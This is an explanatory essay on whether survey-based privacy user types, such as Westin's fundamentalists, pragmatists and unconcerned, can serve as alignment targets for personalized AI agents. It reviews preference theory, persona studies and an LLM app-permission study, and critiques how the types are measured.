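# Survey-Based User Types as Targets for Personalized AI Alignment

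## What user types are and how AI agents are made to follow them

A user typology sorts people into a few named types, usually from their answers to a survey. Privacy researchers sort people by attitudes to personal data, investment firms sort clients by tolerance for risk, and psychologists sort people by personality. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a person through tools such as email) can write one of these types into an agent's instructions, so that the agent acts as a user of that type would want. Researchers have to test how often such an agent does what its actual user wants, and they have tested the privacy types most.

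Suppose a user asks an agent with access to their email and calendar to move Thursday's meeting with a client. The client replies that Friday works and asks what came up. The calendar shows a hospital appointment on Thursday morning, and an email from the week before names the clinic. The agent can leave the question unanswered, mention a medical appointment, or name the clinic. It has no instructions about this client or medical matters. Its prompt (the text a model receives before it acts) contains one line about the user, which describes them as a "privacy pragmatist".

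Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a fuller description of the pragmatist for AgentCIScope, their test of how agents handle private data. Their pragmatist accepts disclosure that is necessary for the work and objects to disclosure that is "merely convenient or thorough". An agent following that description would leave the clinic's name out of the reply, but it is less clear whether it should mention "a medical appointment". The client can agree to Friday without knowing about the appointment. But a client whose meeting has already moved twice may expect a reason, and some pragmatists would give one to keep the relationship warm, while others would not. The agent has to choose, and agents do get such choices wrong. In one run of the test, an agent asked to update a hiring manager on a candidate included the candidate's background-check record.

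### Fitting a model to one person

An agent of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Alignment is the further work of making the model's behavior fit what people want. Developers usually collect many people's judgments of the model's answers and train the model toward the answers that people on the whole prefer. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, express this as an average. For a situation *c* and a possible response *y*:

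π_social(*y* | *c*) = average over all users *u* of π_personal(*y* | *u*, *c*)

The right-hand side averages, across users, the probability of a response that would suit each user. The left-hand side is what general alignment aims at. Suppose 70 out of 100 users want the agent to give no reason and 30 want it to mention an appointment. A model that reproduced the average would give no reason 70 percent of the time for every user, and would match the user's wish in only 58 out of 100 cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Never giving a reason would match 70, but it would fail the same 30 users every time.

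Personalized alignment tries to improve on this. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as tailoring models to individual users' preferences. In Guan and colleagues' framework, the model follows those preferences only within the bounds of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a user's fondness for secrecy would not allow the agent to make up a flat tire.

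Developers can tailor a model by training separate parameters for each user, turning a user's history into a list of numbers that the model takes as input, connecting the model to a database about the user, or describing the user in the prompt. Sources differ on which of these methods count as alignment. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) treats prompting as part of the model's input and uses "alignment" only for changes to the objective. By that narrower definition, putting a user type in a prompt is a low-effort way to pursue personalized alignment, but it is not an alignment method.

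An easy way to make a model act on behalf of a user or type of user is persona conditioning, which means putting a description of them in the model's prompt. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes the usual form as an instruction to "act as" a person with certain characteristics. The model itself does not change. A developer can write the description in a minute, and the user can read it and object to it, which isn't possible with a list of numbers. Reusens and colleagues compare the arrangement to a principal-agent problem in economics. The user delegates a decision to an agent that cannot see the user's preferences and has to rely on proxies, such as the prompt, past behavior and demographic data.

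A user type is a coarse proxy, as the structure of a data-sharing decision shows. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision in steps. The user gives the agent a task, and a third party asks for data. The agent looks up the data and the user's earlier judgments on such requests, then shares, refuses, or asks the user. Asking every time would defeat the purpose, since constant interruptions lead to "privacy fatigue" and people stop paying attention.

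Each request in their scheme has five features: the kind of data, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or condition of the sharing. In the calendar case, these are a hospital appointment, the user, the agent, a client, and moving a meeting. The phrase "privacy pragmatist" doesn't specify any of these features. They come from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its context.

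A prompt can include more specific information than a user type. Flemings and colleagues discuss prompts with general norms about what most people accept, rules the user has stated, and the user's own past decisions. They illustrate the weakness of norms with a restaurant that asks for a phone number to make a reservation. Most people find this acceptable, but a user with a history of restricting what they share might refuse. A type could in principle distinguish this user from most people, but it doesn't include what the user did the last time a restaurant asked.

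### Westin's three types

The best-known privacy types come from Alan Westin, a professor of public law and government at Columbia University. *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000* (Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues, 2014) reports that he conducted more than thirty privacy surveys between 1978 and 2004. In his description, privacy fundamentalists think that companies should not be able to acquire personal information for their own needs, that people should refuse to provide it, and that the law should protect them better. The privacy unconcerned think that the benefits they get from companies far outweigh any abuse of their data and see no need for more regulation. Privacy pragmatists weigh the benefits and risks of sharing, the protections in place and their trust in the organization before deciding whether to share.

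*Systematic review on privacy categorisation* (Inverardi, Migliarini and Palmiero, 2023) reports that Westin's 2002 summary classed about 25 percent of the US public as fundamentalists, 20 percent as unconcerned and 55 percent as pragmatists. The work grew out of Westin's consulting for companies that dealt heavily in information, and he did not publish it in academic journals, so few outsiders examined it in depth. He first divided people into the three groups in surveys in 1990 and 1991. In 1995 he introduced the Privacy Segmentation Index, or Westin index, which assigns people a type based on three questions about consumers' control over their data, the conduct of businesses, and the protection that laws and organizations provide. None of the questions is about a specific disclosure to a specific recipient.

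According to Inverardi and colleagues, Westin's types went on from market research to influence US privacy regulation, whose "notice and choice" approach relies on consumers being pragmatists who read about the trade-offs and choose accordingly. Other researchers built rival schemes, calling their types segments, clusters, profiles or personas. One scheme from 2002 split the pragmatists in two. Another, from a 2005 study of 171 online shoppers, included a "profiling averse" group, who worried most about revealing their interests, hobbies and health. That group matters for the calendar case because Westin's three types differ mainly in how much people worry, rather than in what they worry about. Someone who freely gives out a home address but guards every medical detail has no obvious place among them.

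### Target, prior and test device

A developer can use a type as a target, a prior or a test device, but evidence that would justify one use does little to justify the others.

A user type is a target when it is the standard the agent has to meet. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that answers websites' consent requests. For an "Unconcerned" user, it might accept analytics cookies on news sites without asking, and for a "Fundamentalist", it would reject third-party tracking. Justifying this requires evidence that individual users of a type want the individual decisions that follow from it. Showing that unconcerned people worry less on average is not enough. Another obstacle is that the EU's GDPR requires consent to be "specific", so Freiberger presents the agent as a decision aid that the user configures and audits, rather than as a legal proxy.

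The proposal also uses the type as a prior, or first guess, that later evidence revises. New users lose patience with long set-up questionnaires, so they would fill in a short self-assessment of their motivation and privacy knowledge. The agent could then adjust the profile based on usage data on the user's device, and would leave unclear or risky cases to the user.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, give the mathematics for learning of this kind. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis *R* about how the user values an action in a given context, in the light of the history *H* so far. When the user reacts with feedback *f* in context *C*, Bayes' rule yields the new probabilities:

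P(*R* | *H*, *f*) ∝ P(*f* | *R*, *C*) × P(*R* | *H*)

A user's type could supply an agent's starting probabilities before it has any history with the user. Suppose the type makes it 80 percent likely that the user objects to any mention of health. The user then tells the agent to mention the appointment, which someone who does not object is nine times as likely to do. The probability of an objection falls to about 31 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent might instead begin from the permissions a user has already set for other applications on a phone. They do not start from Westin's types, which they regard as unproven predictors of how people react to specific scenarios.

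The argument for using a type as a prior is that an agent that starts from it should make fewer mistakes, or ask fewer questions, than one that starts from the population average. Even a weakly predictive type can achieve this, and a wrong type does limited harm where the user notices the errors and corrects them. Disclosures are an exception, because the user cannot take back the name of the clinic once the client has read it.

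Developers can use types to simulate varied users and test an agent before real people use it. Guo and colleagues, for example, have a model play each of Westin's three types, and they count an item as private only if all three object to its disclosure. The simulated users in such a test need to cover the range of real opinion together, but none has to match a real person.

Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, measure accuracy separately for individuals and populations. Their system, Narriva, condenses a person's survey answers into a short written persona, from which a model predicts the person's answers to other questions. Individual accuracy is the share of those other questions on which the model's answer matches the person's. For populations, they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between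 the predicted and real shares for each possible answer. A model can do perfectly on the population measure while getting every individual wrong. For example, if 50 people in 100 would share their location and 50 would refuse, a model that predicts the opposite for each person still predicts a 50-50 split, so the distance is zero. Personas like these might be useful for testing what a service's users as a whole will accept, but they would be worse than random guessing as instructions to one person's agent.

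### From survey answers to the agent's decision

When a developer uses a type as a target, the path from the user to the agent's decision runs through five stages:

1. The user answers survey questions, for instance on whether most businesses handle personal information properly.
2. A scoring rule turns the answers into a type.
3. The developer turns the type into a description and puts it in the prompt.
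4. The model combines the description with the request at hand and decides.
5. Someone compares the decision with what the user wants.

Most of these steps lose information, but the step from type to description also adds some. The Westin index classifies anyone with mixed answers as a pragmatist, while the description says that pragmatists weigh costs and benefits before each disclosure. Woodruff and colleagues explain that Westin drew on other survey items for his descriptions. A user who simply distrusts companies and trusts the law may therefore get an agent that imitates a habit of weighing costs and benefits, even though nobody measured whether the user has that habit.

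A type is a sound target only if four conditions hold. The survey has to measure the type well, so that people in different types differ in the way the names suggest. A person's type has to stay the same at least from the survey to the decision. The type has to predict specific preferences, such as whether a particular client may hear about a particular appointment. Finally, the model has to apply the type's description correctly.

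Personalization research often assumes that users have lasting, general preferences. Guan and colleagues observe that most studies treat a user's stated preferences as constant across contexts because anything else is hard to implement, although the same user may want a professional answer in a technical discussion and a sympathetic one in a casual chat. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) raises a related doubt about methods that fit models to different personas, which usually assume a preference stable enough to describe and optimize. In that study of expert evaluation, even the experts' own criteria and reasons did not seem to capture fully how they scored. A three-way label provides far less information than an expert's written criteria.

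The model can introduce errors even when the user type is perfectly accurate. Reusens and colleagues collect findings that models follow personas inconsistently, do worse with uncommon preferences, and fall back on stereotypes; a carelessly written persona can also push a model to extremes.

Failures compound across the four conditions. If each condition held for 90% of users, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66%. The final score alone is not enough to identify which condition failed. It can also make the method look better than it is, since an agent may reach the right decision by luck or because nearly everyone wants the same thing.

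The comparison at the end also needs a record of what the user wants. *PrivacySIM* (2026) takes that record from five published user studies. A model receives a real participant's persona, which can include demographics, earlier experiences and privacy attitudes, and each of its answers is scored by how closely it matches the participant's own. In one study, about consulting a language model on health matters, some of the answers are ratings on a five-point scale. A rating given to a researcher is decent evidence of a preference, but the same person might want something else when a client actually asks about a particular Thursday.

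## What counts as what a user wants

A survey answer and a tap on a phone can both record what someone wants, and the two can conflict. Suppose a user says in a survey that privacy matters greatly to her, then taps "allow" when a newly installed photo app asks for access to her contacts, because she assumes the app will use them to find her friends. She would refuse if she knew that the company wants the phone numbers so it can send advertisements to everyone in her address book.

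Researchers could judge an agent that answers such requests for her by any of five yardsticks:

| Yardstick | What it records | Verdict on the request |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude | Her stated attitude to privacy as a whole | Probably refuse |
| Specific preference | What she wants for this data, recipient and purpose | Allow for finding friends, refuse for advertising |
| Actual choice | What she did when the app asked | Allow |
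| Reflective choice | What she chooses after seeing the facts and reasons, with a chance to revise | Refuse |
| The user's good | What makes her life go better, whatever she thinks about it | Depends on what follows |

Her general attitude and her actual choice conflict, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. Her specific preferences are consistent, because finding friends and advertising are different purposes. They seem to conflict with her choice only because the phone's record of it omits the purpose. Before making a reflective choice, she would also hear reasons, such as the fact that her friends never agreed to receive advertisements. Her good is separate from what she prefers or chooses, because if she has just moved to a new city and lost touch with people, the app might do her more good than harm even on terms she would reject.

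*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) works through a similar list for AI in general. Its nearest equivalent of reflective choice is "informed preferences", meaning what a person would want if they were rational and informed. Nobody can observe these directly, so someone has to correct the preferences people actually show. A fully informed person can also still want something harmful. Well-being avoids that problem, and researchers can collect data on what makes lives go well. But most accounts of well-being include autonomy, so an agent that overrode the user for her own good would take away part of her well-being.

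### The case for going by choices

An agent can observe choices without interrupting anyone, and it doesn't have to trust what people say about themselves. Economists have a theory to go with this, revealed preference, on which a person who chooses one option when another is available prefers the first. Many AI methods rest on the same idea. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize it, but they also set out the usual formula, Boltzmann rationality, which allows for mistakes:

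P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[*U*(*c*)])

Here *U* is utility, a number for how much the person prefers an outcome, and E[*U*(*c*)] is the utility they can expect from choice *c*. β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. Suppose β is 1 and refusing is worth two units more to the user than allowing. Under the formula, she would tap "allow" about 12 percent of the time (1 / (1 + e²)). One tap is therefore weak evidence of her preference, but twenty would show it fairly clearly.

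This works if mistakes are random, but hers is not. She would tap "allow" every time as long as nobody told her about the advertising, so a longer record would only make the agent more confident of the wrong conclusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people depart from their best option in systematic ways. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* adds that many different sets of preferences fit the same behavior. The tap fits a user who doesn't mind sharing contacts, one who minds but wants the feature more, and one who just wanted to close the dialog box. These users would want different things at the next request.

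The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that we can't infer a person's preference from a choice without knowing what they believed was on offer, because the choice depends on both the preference and the belief. Thoma replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that economists need to refer to the mind only to describe the options a person is choosing between, and can still treat preference itself as a matter of behavior. On this reply, the user did reveal a preference when she chose "share my contacts to find friends" over "don't share them". This is a reasonable defense of the theory but little help to an agent, because the phone records that she allowed access but not what she thought she was allowing.

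In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Amartya Sen objected that economists make a single preference ordering stand for a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done, and their actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he writes, "must be a bit of a fool". The user could allow access, believe that apps shouldn't take her friends' numbers, and be better off without the app, all at once. Hausman disagrees. He thinks economists can explain and predict choices with one ranking, provided it reflects everything that motivates the person, including moral commitments. That is a fair answer when the aim is prediction. But Hausman accepts that such a ranking may rest on whim or ignorance, and an agent acting for someone has reason to care about that.

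*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies four kinds of preference that can mislead an AI system: underspecified, misinformed, harmful and adaptive. The user's tap reflects a misinformed preference. A preference is adaptive when a person has come to want only what they can get. Someone who has found that apps stop working when refused may stop wanting anything else, and an agent that learned from their taps would make that resignation permanent.

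### Preferences formed in the asking

In the cases so far, the user has a preference, but her tap is a poor measure of it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews evidence that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and that how they are asked helps shape it. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, participants chose between two bets using chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the long shot.

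Slovic and his colleagues traced most such reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar prize, and when the prizes were instead items such as dinners and movie passes, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. Another experiment offered people either cleaner air or a better computer. They tended to choose the air but put a higher money value on the computer, perhaps because people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air are nobler. The same may well be true of privacy. A user could sincerely call privacy important in a survey, where the question invites noble reasons, and just as sincerely share their contacts with an app that offers a feature in return.

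Economists suspected that the reversals came from flaws in the experiments. Grether and Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, designed a study to address them, and still found the reversals. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently arrive at stable preferences when they learn from the consequences of their choices. Permission requests provide repetition but little feedback, since the user seldom finds out where her contact data went.

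Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct preferences, and they stress that people do so from reasons and values. A bare ranking of two options leaves out the user's reason for it, so it is little help in predicting her choices in new cases. If she refuses because her friends never agreed, she may also object to an app that uploads group photos, but she may not if her reason is that she hates advertising. They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of aiming at the user's preferences. One worry is that shared standards don't settle how much this particular user wants to share, and that they give other people a say over her data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do leave room for learning from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. App permissions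 may be narrow enough, but the work of an agent that writes to clients, doctors and relatives probably isn't.

### The ETH Zurich study of app permissions

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) judged one set of model decisions by several standards. The team, based mainly at ETH Zurich, recruited smartphone users in the US and UK and kept 307 after quality checks. Each participant wrote a privacy statement by answering four questions about how comfortable they are with sharing, how they trade privacy against convenience, which information they find sensitive, and whom they trust. Each then decided on about 50 permission requests from well-known apps. In one, the dating app Tinder asks for the user's contacts to hide their profile from people they know. After excluding answers such as "not sure", the team had 14,682 decisions to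 allow or deny, across 111 tasks.

The team first gave the tasks to six language models without any privacy statements. Their answers matched the majority of participants on 75 to 86 percent of tasks, depending on the model. But participants often disagreed with one another. More than 75 percent of them took the same side on only four of the 15 requests that the team classed as matters of personal preference. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched individual participants' decisions 66.5 percent of the time, and Mistral Medium 3 matched them 67.4 percent of the time. For one participant, Mistral Medium 3 matched only 27 percent of decisions.

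Adding each user's own statement to the prompt raised average agreement slightly, to 70.4 percent for GPT-4o and 69.9 percent for Mistral's model. Changes for individual users ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. Some users reached 100 percent agreement, but the lowest score fell to 22 percent with GPT-4o and 17 percent with Mistral's model.

The team read the statements of the ten users who had gained most and the ten who had lost most. The gainers had made strong statements and acted on them. One, for example, wrote that they grant every permission an app requests, and their decisions matched. Some of the losers had made equally strong statements but done the opposite, while others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions. Twenty users are too few to settle anything, but the balanced ones raise a concern about using Westin's types as targets, because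 one would expect the same pattern from privacy pragmatists, the most common of those types. Newer models might apply a statement more skillfully, but they can't extract from it a preference that the user never wrote down.

The decisions fall somewhere between specific preferences and actual choices, because participants were role-playing and no app received their data. As a check, some participants reported the permissions on their own phones. In the study, they had chosen "allow" for 77 percent of the 472 permissions they had granted in real life.

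Participants then saw up to eight of GPT-4o's personalized decisions, each with the model's reasons, and said whether they agreed. This gave 1,298 judgments. In 611 of these cases, the participant and the model had at first disagreed over whether to grant access. After seeing the model's reasons, participants preferred its choice in 49 percent of those 611 cases, rejected it in 42 percent, and were unsure in the rest.

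The team also expected the model to refuse six requests that had no apparent benefit or no connection with what the user was doing, such as Instagram asking for the camera when someone likes a post. On these, GPT-4o matched the user's first decision 55 percent of the time. The score rose to 79 percent if the team also counted disagreements in which users would side with the model, going by the feedback, and to 93 percent if it instead counted disagreements in which the model refused as expected. The model's decisions are the same in all three figures. The study's headline success rate of 79 to 99 percent comes from adjusted scores like these, so it doesn't measure how often the model did what users had chosen.

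### Reflection or persuasion

The feedback would count as reflective choice if users changed their minds because they had learned something relevant, and some evidence suggests they did. When the model refused access that the user had allowed, 60 percent of users switched to the model's view, compared with 27 percent when the model allowed access that the user had refused. If users would accept any fluent explanation, they should have switched about equally often in both cases. Those who sided with the model after a disagreement most often said that it had considered details of the app, which they may have overlooked.

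However, caution may simply be easier to defend than convenience. Participants read the model's argument for its decision but none for the opposite one. A single question covered both the decision and its justification, so a "yes" could partly express approval of the reasoning. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate correctness from persuasiveness.

If people construct preferences as they go, the line between the two is hard to draw. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean's version of this problem in medicine. A doctor who explains treatments to a patient helps construct the patient's preference, and has to do so consciously and without dominating. An agent that explains a permission request is in a similar position. A test could show some users the best case for allowing a request and others the best case for refusing it, then give everyone the other side and ask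 again a week later. If their answers still followed whichever case they saw first, that would suggest persuasion. Without such a test, the 49 percent is good evidence that first decisions are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the model's judgment was better.

### Which studies use which yardstick

Researchers mostly use measures that are easy to record. Surveys that sort people into types measure general attitudes, and studies of whether a type lasts measure those attitudes again later. To test whether types predict decisions, researchers usually ask for specific preferences in described situations, though some observe actual choices, such as whether people hand over data. Studies of investors can also use actual choices, because holdings and trades are recorded. The 1,000 people in *PrivacySIM* give specific preferences when a question describes a situation. Tests of preference fine-tuning,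 the further training of a model on people's choices between its answers, tend to measure how users react to a conversation. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people talked to four models without knowing which was which, and the researchers collected ratings, rankings, monetary bids and behavioral signals, which may disagree.

Reflective choice is harder to record, and the feedback that Groschupp and colleagues collected only approximates it. Their standard for clear cases comes closest to the user's good. It works because almost anyone can see that liking a post doesn't require a camera, but an agent could not use it to decide whether a lonely newcomer to a city should share her contacts.

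## How survey answers become a type

The Westin index assigns each person a type from their reactions to three general statements.

### The scoring rule

In paraphrase, the statements are:

1. Consumers have lost all control over how companies collect and use their personal information.
2. Most businesses handle the personal information they collect properly and confidentially.
3. Today's laws and organizational practices protect consumers' privacy reasonably well.

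Respondents mark each statement "strongly disagree", "somewhat disagree", "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". Scoring depends only on whether they agree or disagree, not how strongly. Someone who agrees that consumers have lost control, and disagrees both that businesses behave properly and that the law protects people, is a fundamentalist. Someone who takes the opposite side on all three is unconcerned, and everyone else is a pragmatist.

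Four possible answers to each of three statements give 64 patterns (4 × 4 × 4). Two of the four answers to each statement fall on the fundamentalist side, so 8 patterns (2 × 2 × 2) classify a respondent as a fundamentalist. Another 8 classify a respondent as unconcerned, and the remaining 48 are all counted as pragmatist, since no answer identifies that type directly. If respondents answered at random, 75 percent would be classified as pragmatists. Westin's figure of 55 percent is lower, presumably because people who distrust companies tend to distrust the law as well. But the rule would tend to produce a majority of pragmatists in any case, so that majority is weak evidence that most people are pragmatic.

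Four invented respondents show how the rule treats individuals:

| | Consumers have lost control | Businesses behave properly | The law protects people | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Somewhat disagree | Fundamentalist |
| Ben | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Somewhat agree | Pragmatist |
| Carla | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Somewhat agree | Pragmatist |
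| Dev | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Somewhat disagree | Pragmatist |

Ana's and Ben's answers differ by one step on one statement, and they get different types. Carla distrusts companies more than Ana does, but she counts as a pragmatist because she thinks the law works tolerably well. Dev takes the opposite side from Carla on every statement and is also a pragmatist, so a developer who writes one prompt for pragmatists writes it for both Carla and Dev.

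A survey could instead add up the answers, scoring each from 0 for the most relaxed to 3 for the most worried. Ana would score 6, Ben 5, Carla 7 and Dev 2. Across all 64 patterns of answers, fundamentalists would score 6 to 9, pragmatists 2 to 7 and the unconcerned 0 to 3, so some pragmatists would score as more worried than some fundamentalists. Changing one answer could also move any pragmatist to another type, because two of their answers lean one way and the third leans the other.

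### What the statements measure

The index is a passable measure of trust in companies and regulation, but its statements don't show whether a pragmatist bargains in the way Westin describes. Ben could bargain carefully, refuse every company on principle while thinking well of the legislature, or accept every request without reading it. The index therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of how people decide.

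The statements are also partly about facts, such as how well the law protects consumers. A person who moves from a US state with few privacy rules to the EU could therefore change from a fundamentalist to a pragmatist without wanting anything different. People can also be wrong about the facts. In a survey of Californians quoted in flyingpenguin's *Privacy Research Challenges Self-Regulation*, fundamentalists were much more likely to be right about privacy rules.

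Chris Jay Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban of Berkeley surveyed US internet and mobile phone users by telephone over four years. According to their abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin's Privacy Classifications of Consumers*, they found an apparent gap in consumers' knowledge of business practices and legal protections, and found that people classed as pragmatists departed from Westin's model when directly presented with the trade of data for a service. They conclude that pragmatists are making choices in a market they don't understand well, and are not pragmatic at all.

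Two people who want the same thing can be assigned different types because of what they know. Suppose two users both want to keep their health data away from advertisers. One knows that US health-privacy law doesn't cover most fitness apps, and so disagrees that the law protects people. The other assumes it does, and agrees. If both also distrust companies, the first is classified as a fundamentalist and the second as a pragmatist. An agent that followed these types would share more of the second user's data, even though that user is relying on a protection that doesn't exist.

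Niskanen Center's *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States* defends the index as a useful tool for looking past the heated public debate, on the grounds that people have many values and more privacy can come at the expense of another good. Both points are true, but the index contains no question that would show which goods a respondent would give up privacy for.

Elueze and Quan-Haase (2018), in *Privacy attitudes and concerns in the digital lives of older adults*, defend Westin's types more cautiously. They found the types a useful starting point for understanding 40 residents of East York, in Toronto, aged 65 and over, and they add that a shared scheme makes it easier to compare studies of different populations. However, they assigned people to types by reading interview transcripts using Westin's descriptions, rather than by scoring the three statements. Their findings therefore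 support only the descriptions, and only modestly, because a reader who looks for fundamentalists and pragmatists in a transcript will probably find some.

Age is another rough check, because a sound measure should relate to age similarly across studies. Elueze and Quan-Haase report that Jennifer King found in 2014 that fundamentalists were older and the unconcerned generally younger. An earlier study by Sheehan found that people aged 45 and over were concentrated at both extremes, while younger people were more often in the middle. Only five of the East York interviewees (13 percent) were fundamentalists. The studies drew on different populations and didn't all sort people the same way, so their disagreement doesn't show that the index is at fault, but it does mean that age does little to establish what the index measures.

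### Types built from interviews

Interviews let researchers find types that nobody wrote into a questionnaire. Elueze and Quan-Haase started from Westin's three types and noted everyone who fit them badly. They split the pragmatists into an "intense" group (15 percent of the sample), who understood the trade-off and disclosed information reluctantly, and a "relaxed" group (42 percent), who were less worried but not unconcerned. They added a fifth type, the "cynical expert", for two people who fit nowhere else and believed that breaches of online privacy are inevitable.

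Two people are enough to show that some experts think the data will leak anyway. This view is relevant to an agent because someone who holds it might tell the agent not to bother protecting the data, or might want to keep as much as possible offline. But a sample this small can't show that cynical experts are a type, meaning a group whose members also resemble one another in other ways.

Dupree and colleagues combined interviews with statistical grouping in 2016 and arrived at five personas, which other researchers often take as a point of comparison. Hrynenko (2024), in *Identifying Privacy Personas*, describes how they did it. They gave 32 North Americans aged 22 to 35 a questionnaire and an interview, and coded the responses by hand into traits, meaning short statements of an attitude or habit. A program then grouped people who shared traits. Afterwards the team rated each group's knowledge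 and its motivation, which they defined as the effort people make to protect their privacy or security:

| Persona | Knowledge | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist | High | High |
| Lazy expert | High | Low |
| Technician | Medium | High |
| Amateur | Medium | Medium |
| Marginally concerned | Low | Low |

The table improves on Westin's scheme by separating what people know from how hard they try. Elueze and Quan-Haase interpret the lazy expert, the technician and the amateur as three kinds of pragmatist, but these types would not want the same agent. The technician makes an effort but doesn't know everything, and would probably welcome an agent with more knowledge.

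The lazy expert is harder for an agent to serve because the type doesn't show whether the user wants cookies accepted or rejected. Someone who understands tracking but never opens the cookie menu may not care about tracking, or may care but dislike menus. Both kinds of user behave the same way when they have to manage cookies themselves. If an agent did it for them, the first would want it to accept the cookies and the second would want it to reject them.

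The evidence behind the five personas is also thin. The groups came from 32 people, about six in each, although Dupree and colleagues later ran a validation survey of 200 Americans. When several groups shared a trait, the team removed it and grouped everyone again, which makes the final groups look more distinct than the people in them are. Hrynenko adds that Dupree and colleagues don't report how common each trait was within its group. A persona's description may therefore include an opinion that only one or two of its members expressed.

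### Types built by cluster analysis

Cluster analysis is a statistical method that groups people with similar answers. In a common version, a program starts with each person in a separate group. It merges the two groups that would least increase the differences within groups when combined, then repeats this until everyone is in one group. The researchers look at the resulting tree of merges and decide where to cut it. A cut near the top gives two or three large groups, and a lower cut gives many small ones.

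Biselli, Steinbrink and colleagues (2022) used this method in *On the Challenges of Developing a Concise Questionnaire to Identify Privacy Personas*. They wrote 81 questions, 39 on what people know about privacy and 42 on what they do about it. After quality checks, they had answers from 820 people, in a sample matched to the German population. They dropped questions that nearly everyone answered alike or that fit poorly with the rest, leaving eight on behavior and three on knowledge. They then grouped the 656 people who had answered all eleven.

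The tree suggested either three groups or four. The team chose three, partly because people who scored high on knowledge also tended to score high on behavior (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), and partly because they thought the questionnaire was too weak to support finer distinctions. Since Westin also had three types, they borrowed his names. Their fundamentalists score high on both scales, their pragmatists score in the middle and their unconcerned score low. They didn't check whether Westin's index would classify the same people as fundamentalists, and there is little reason to expect that it would. Westin's statements are about trust, and a well-informed person with careful habits can still trust companies a good deal. A developer who pairs a "pragmatist" score from the German questionnaire with Westin's description of pragmatists would be combining two different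 measures that use the same word.

The questionnaire performed poorly. Reliability, or how consistently people answer questions about the same thing, was 0.78 for behavior but 0.55 for knowledge, and researchers usually ask for at least 0.70. On average, only about a third of the variation in answers reflected the trait the questions were meant to measure. Biselli and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the questionnaire in its current form. They suspect that other typologies would show similar problems if tested, and they give unchecked questionnaires as one reason studies disagree about the number of privacy types.

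The clustering still produced three clear groups. Biselli and colleagues confirmed that knowledge and behavior scores predict a person's group, but this result was almost certain because the program had formed the groups from those scores.

Hrynenko and the coauthor Andrea Cavallaro tried to build a statistical safeguard into the process. They used responses from British social media users aged 25 to 35, who had answered 19 questions about sharing images. Partway through, participants uploaded a recent picture, saw how much a company could infer from it, and tried a filter meant to prevent this. Some answers were ratings and others were free text. To compare two people, the researchers defined a distance:

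distance = max(0, gap in ratings − shared remarks / 67)

The gap in ratings runs from 0 for identical ratings to 1 for opposite ones. Each remark that two people both made, out of 67 possible remarks such as that online privacy is deceptive, reduces the distance between them. Not making a remark doesn't count as disagreeing with it, which is sensible because someone who never mentioned deception may still think online privacy is deceptive. Two people with a rating gap of 0.30 who made two of the same remarks would be 0.27 apart.

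This time the program started with everyone in one group and split it repeatedly. The researchers kept a split only if the resulting groups differed significantly on at least one trait. This sorted 130 people into eight personas, each with 11 to 23 people. For instance, the "in-control sceptic" feels in charge of their data and doubts the filter, while the "helpless protector" barely understands what happens to their data and would use the filter occasionally.

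The significance test is weaker evidence for the personas than it seems. If 130 people were divided by height into a shorter and a taller half, a test would find a highly significant difference in height between the halves, even though height has no natural break. Hrynenko and Cavallaro's procedure has much the same flaw. They discarded the traits that separated people least, formed groups using the remaining traits, and then tested whether the groups differed on those same traits. They kept 50 responses for validation, but they had already used these to help define the traits, and 50 people spread over eight personas leaves about six for each. The personas also depend heavily on people's opinions of an image filter, which would be of little use to an agent deciding what to tell a client about a hospital appointment.

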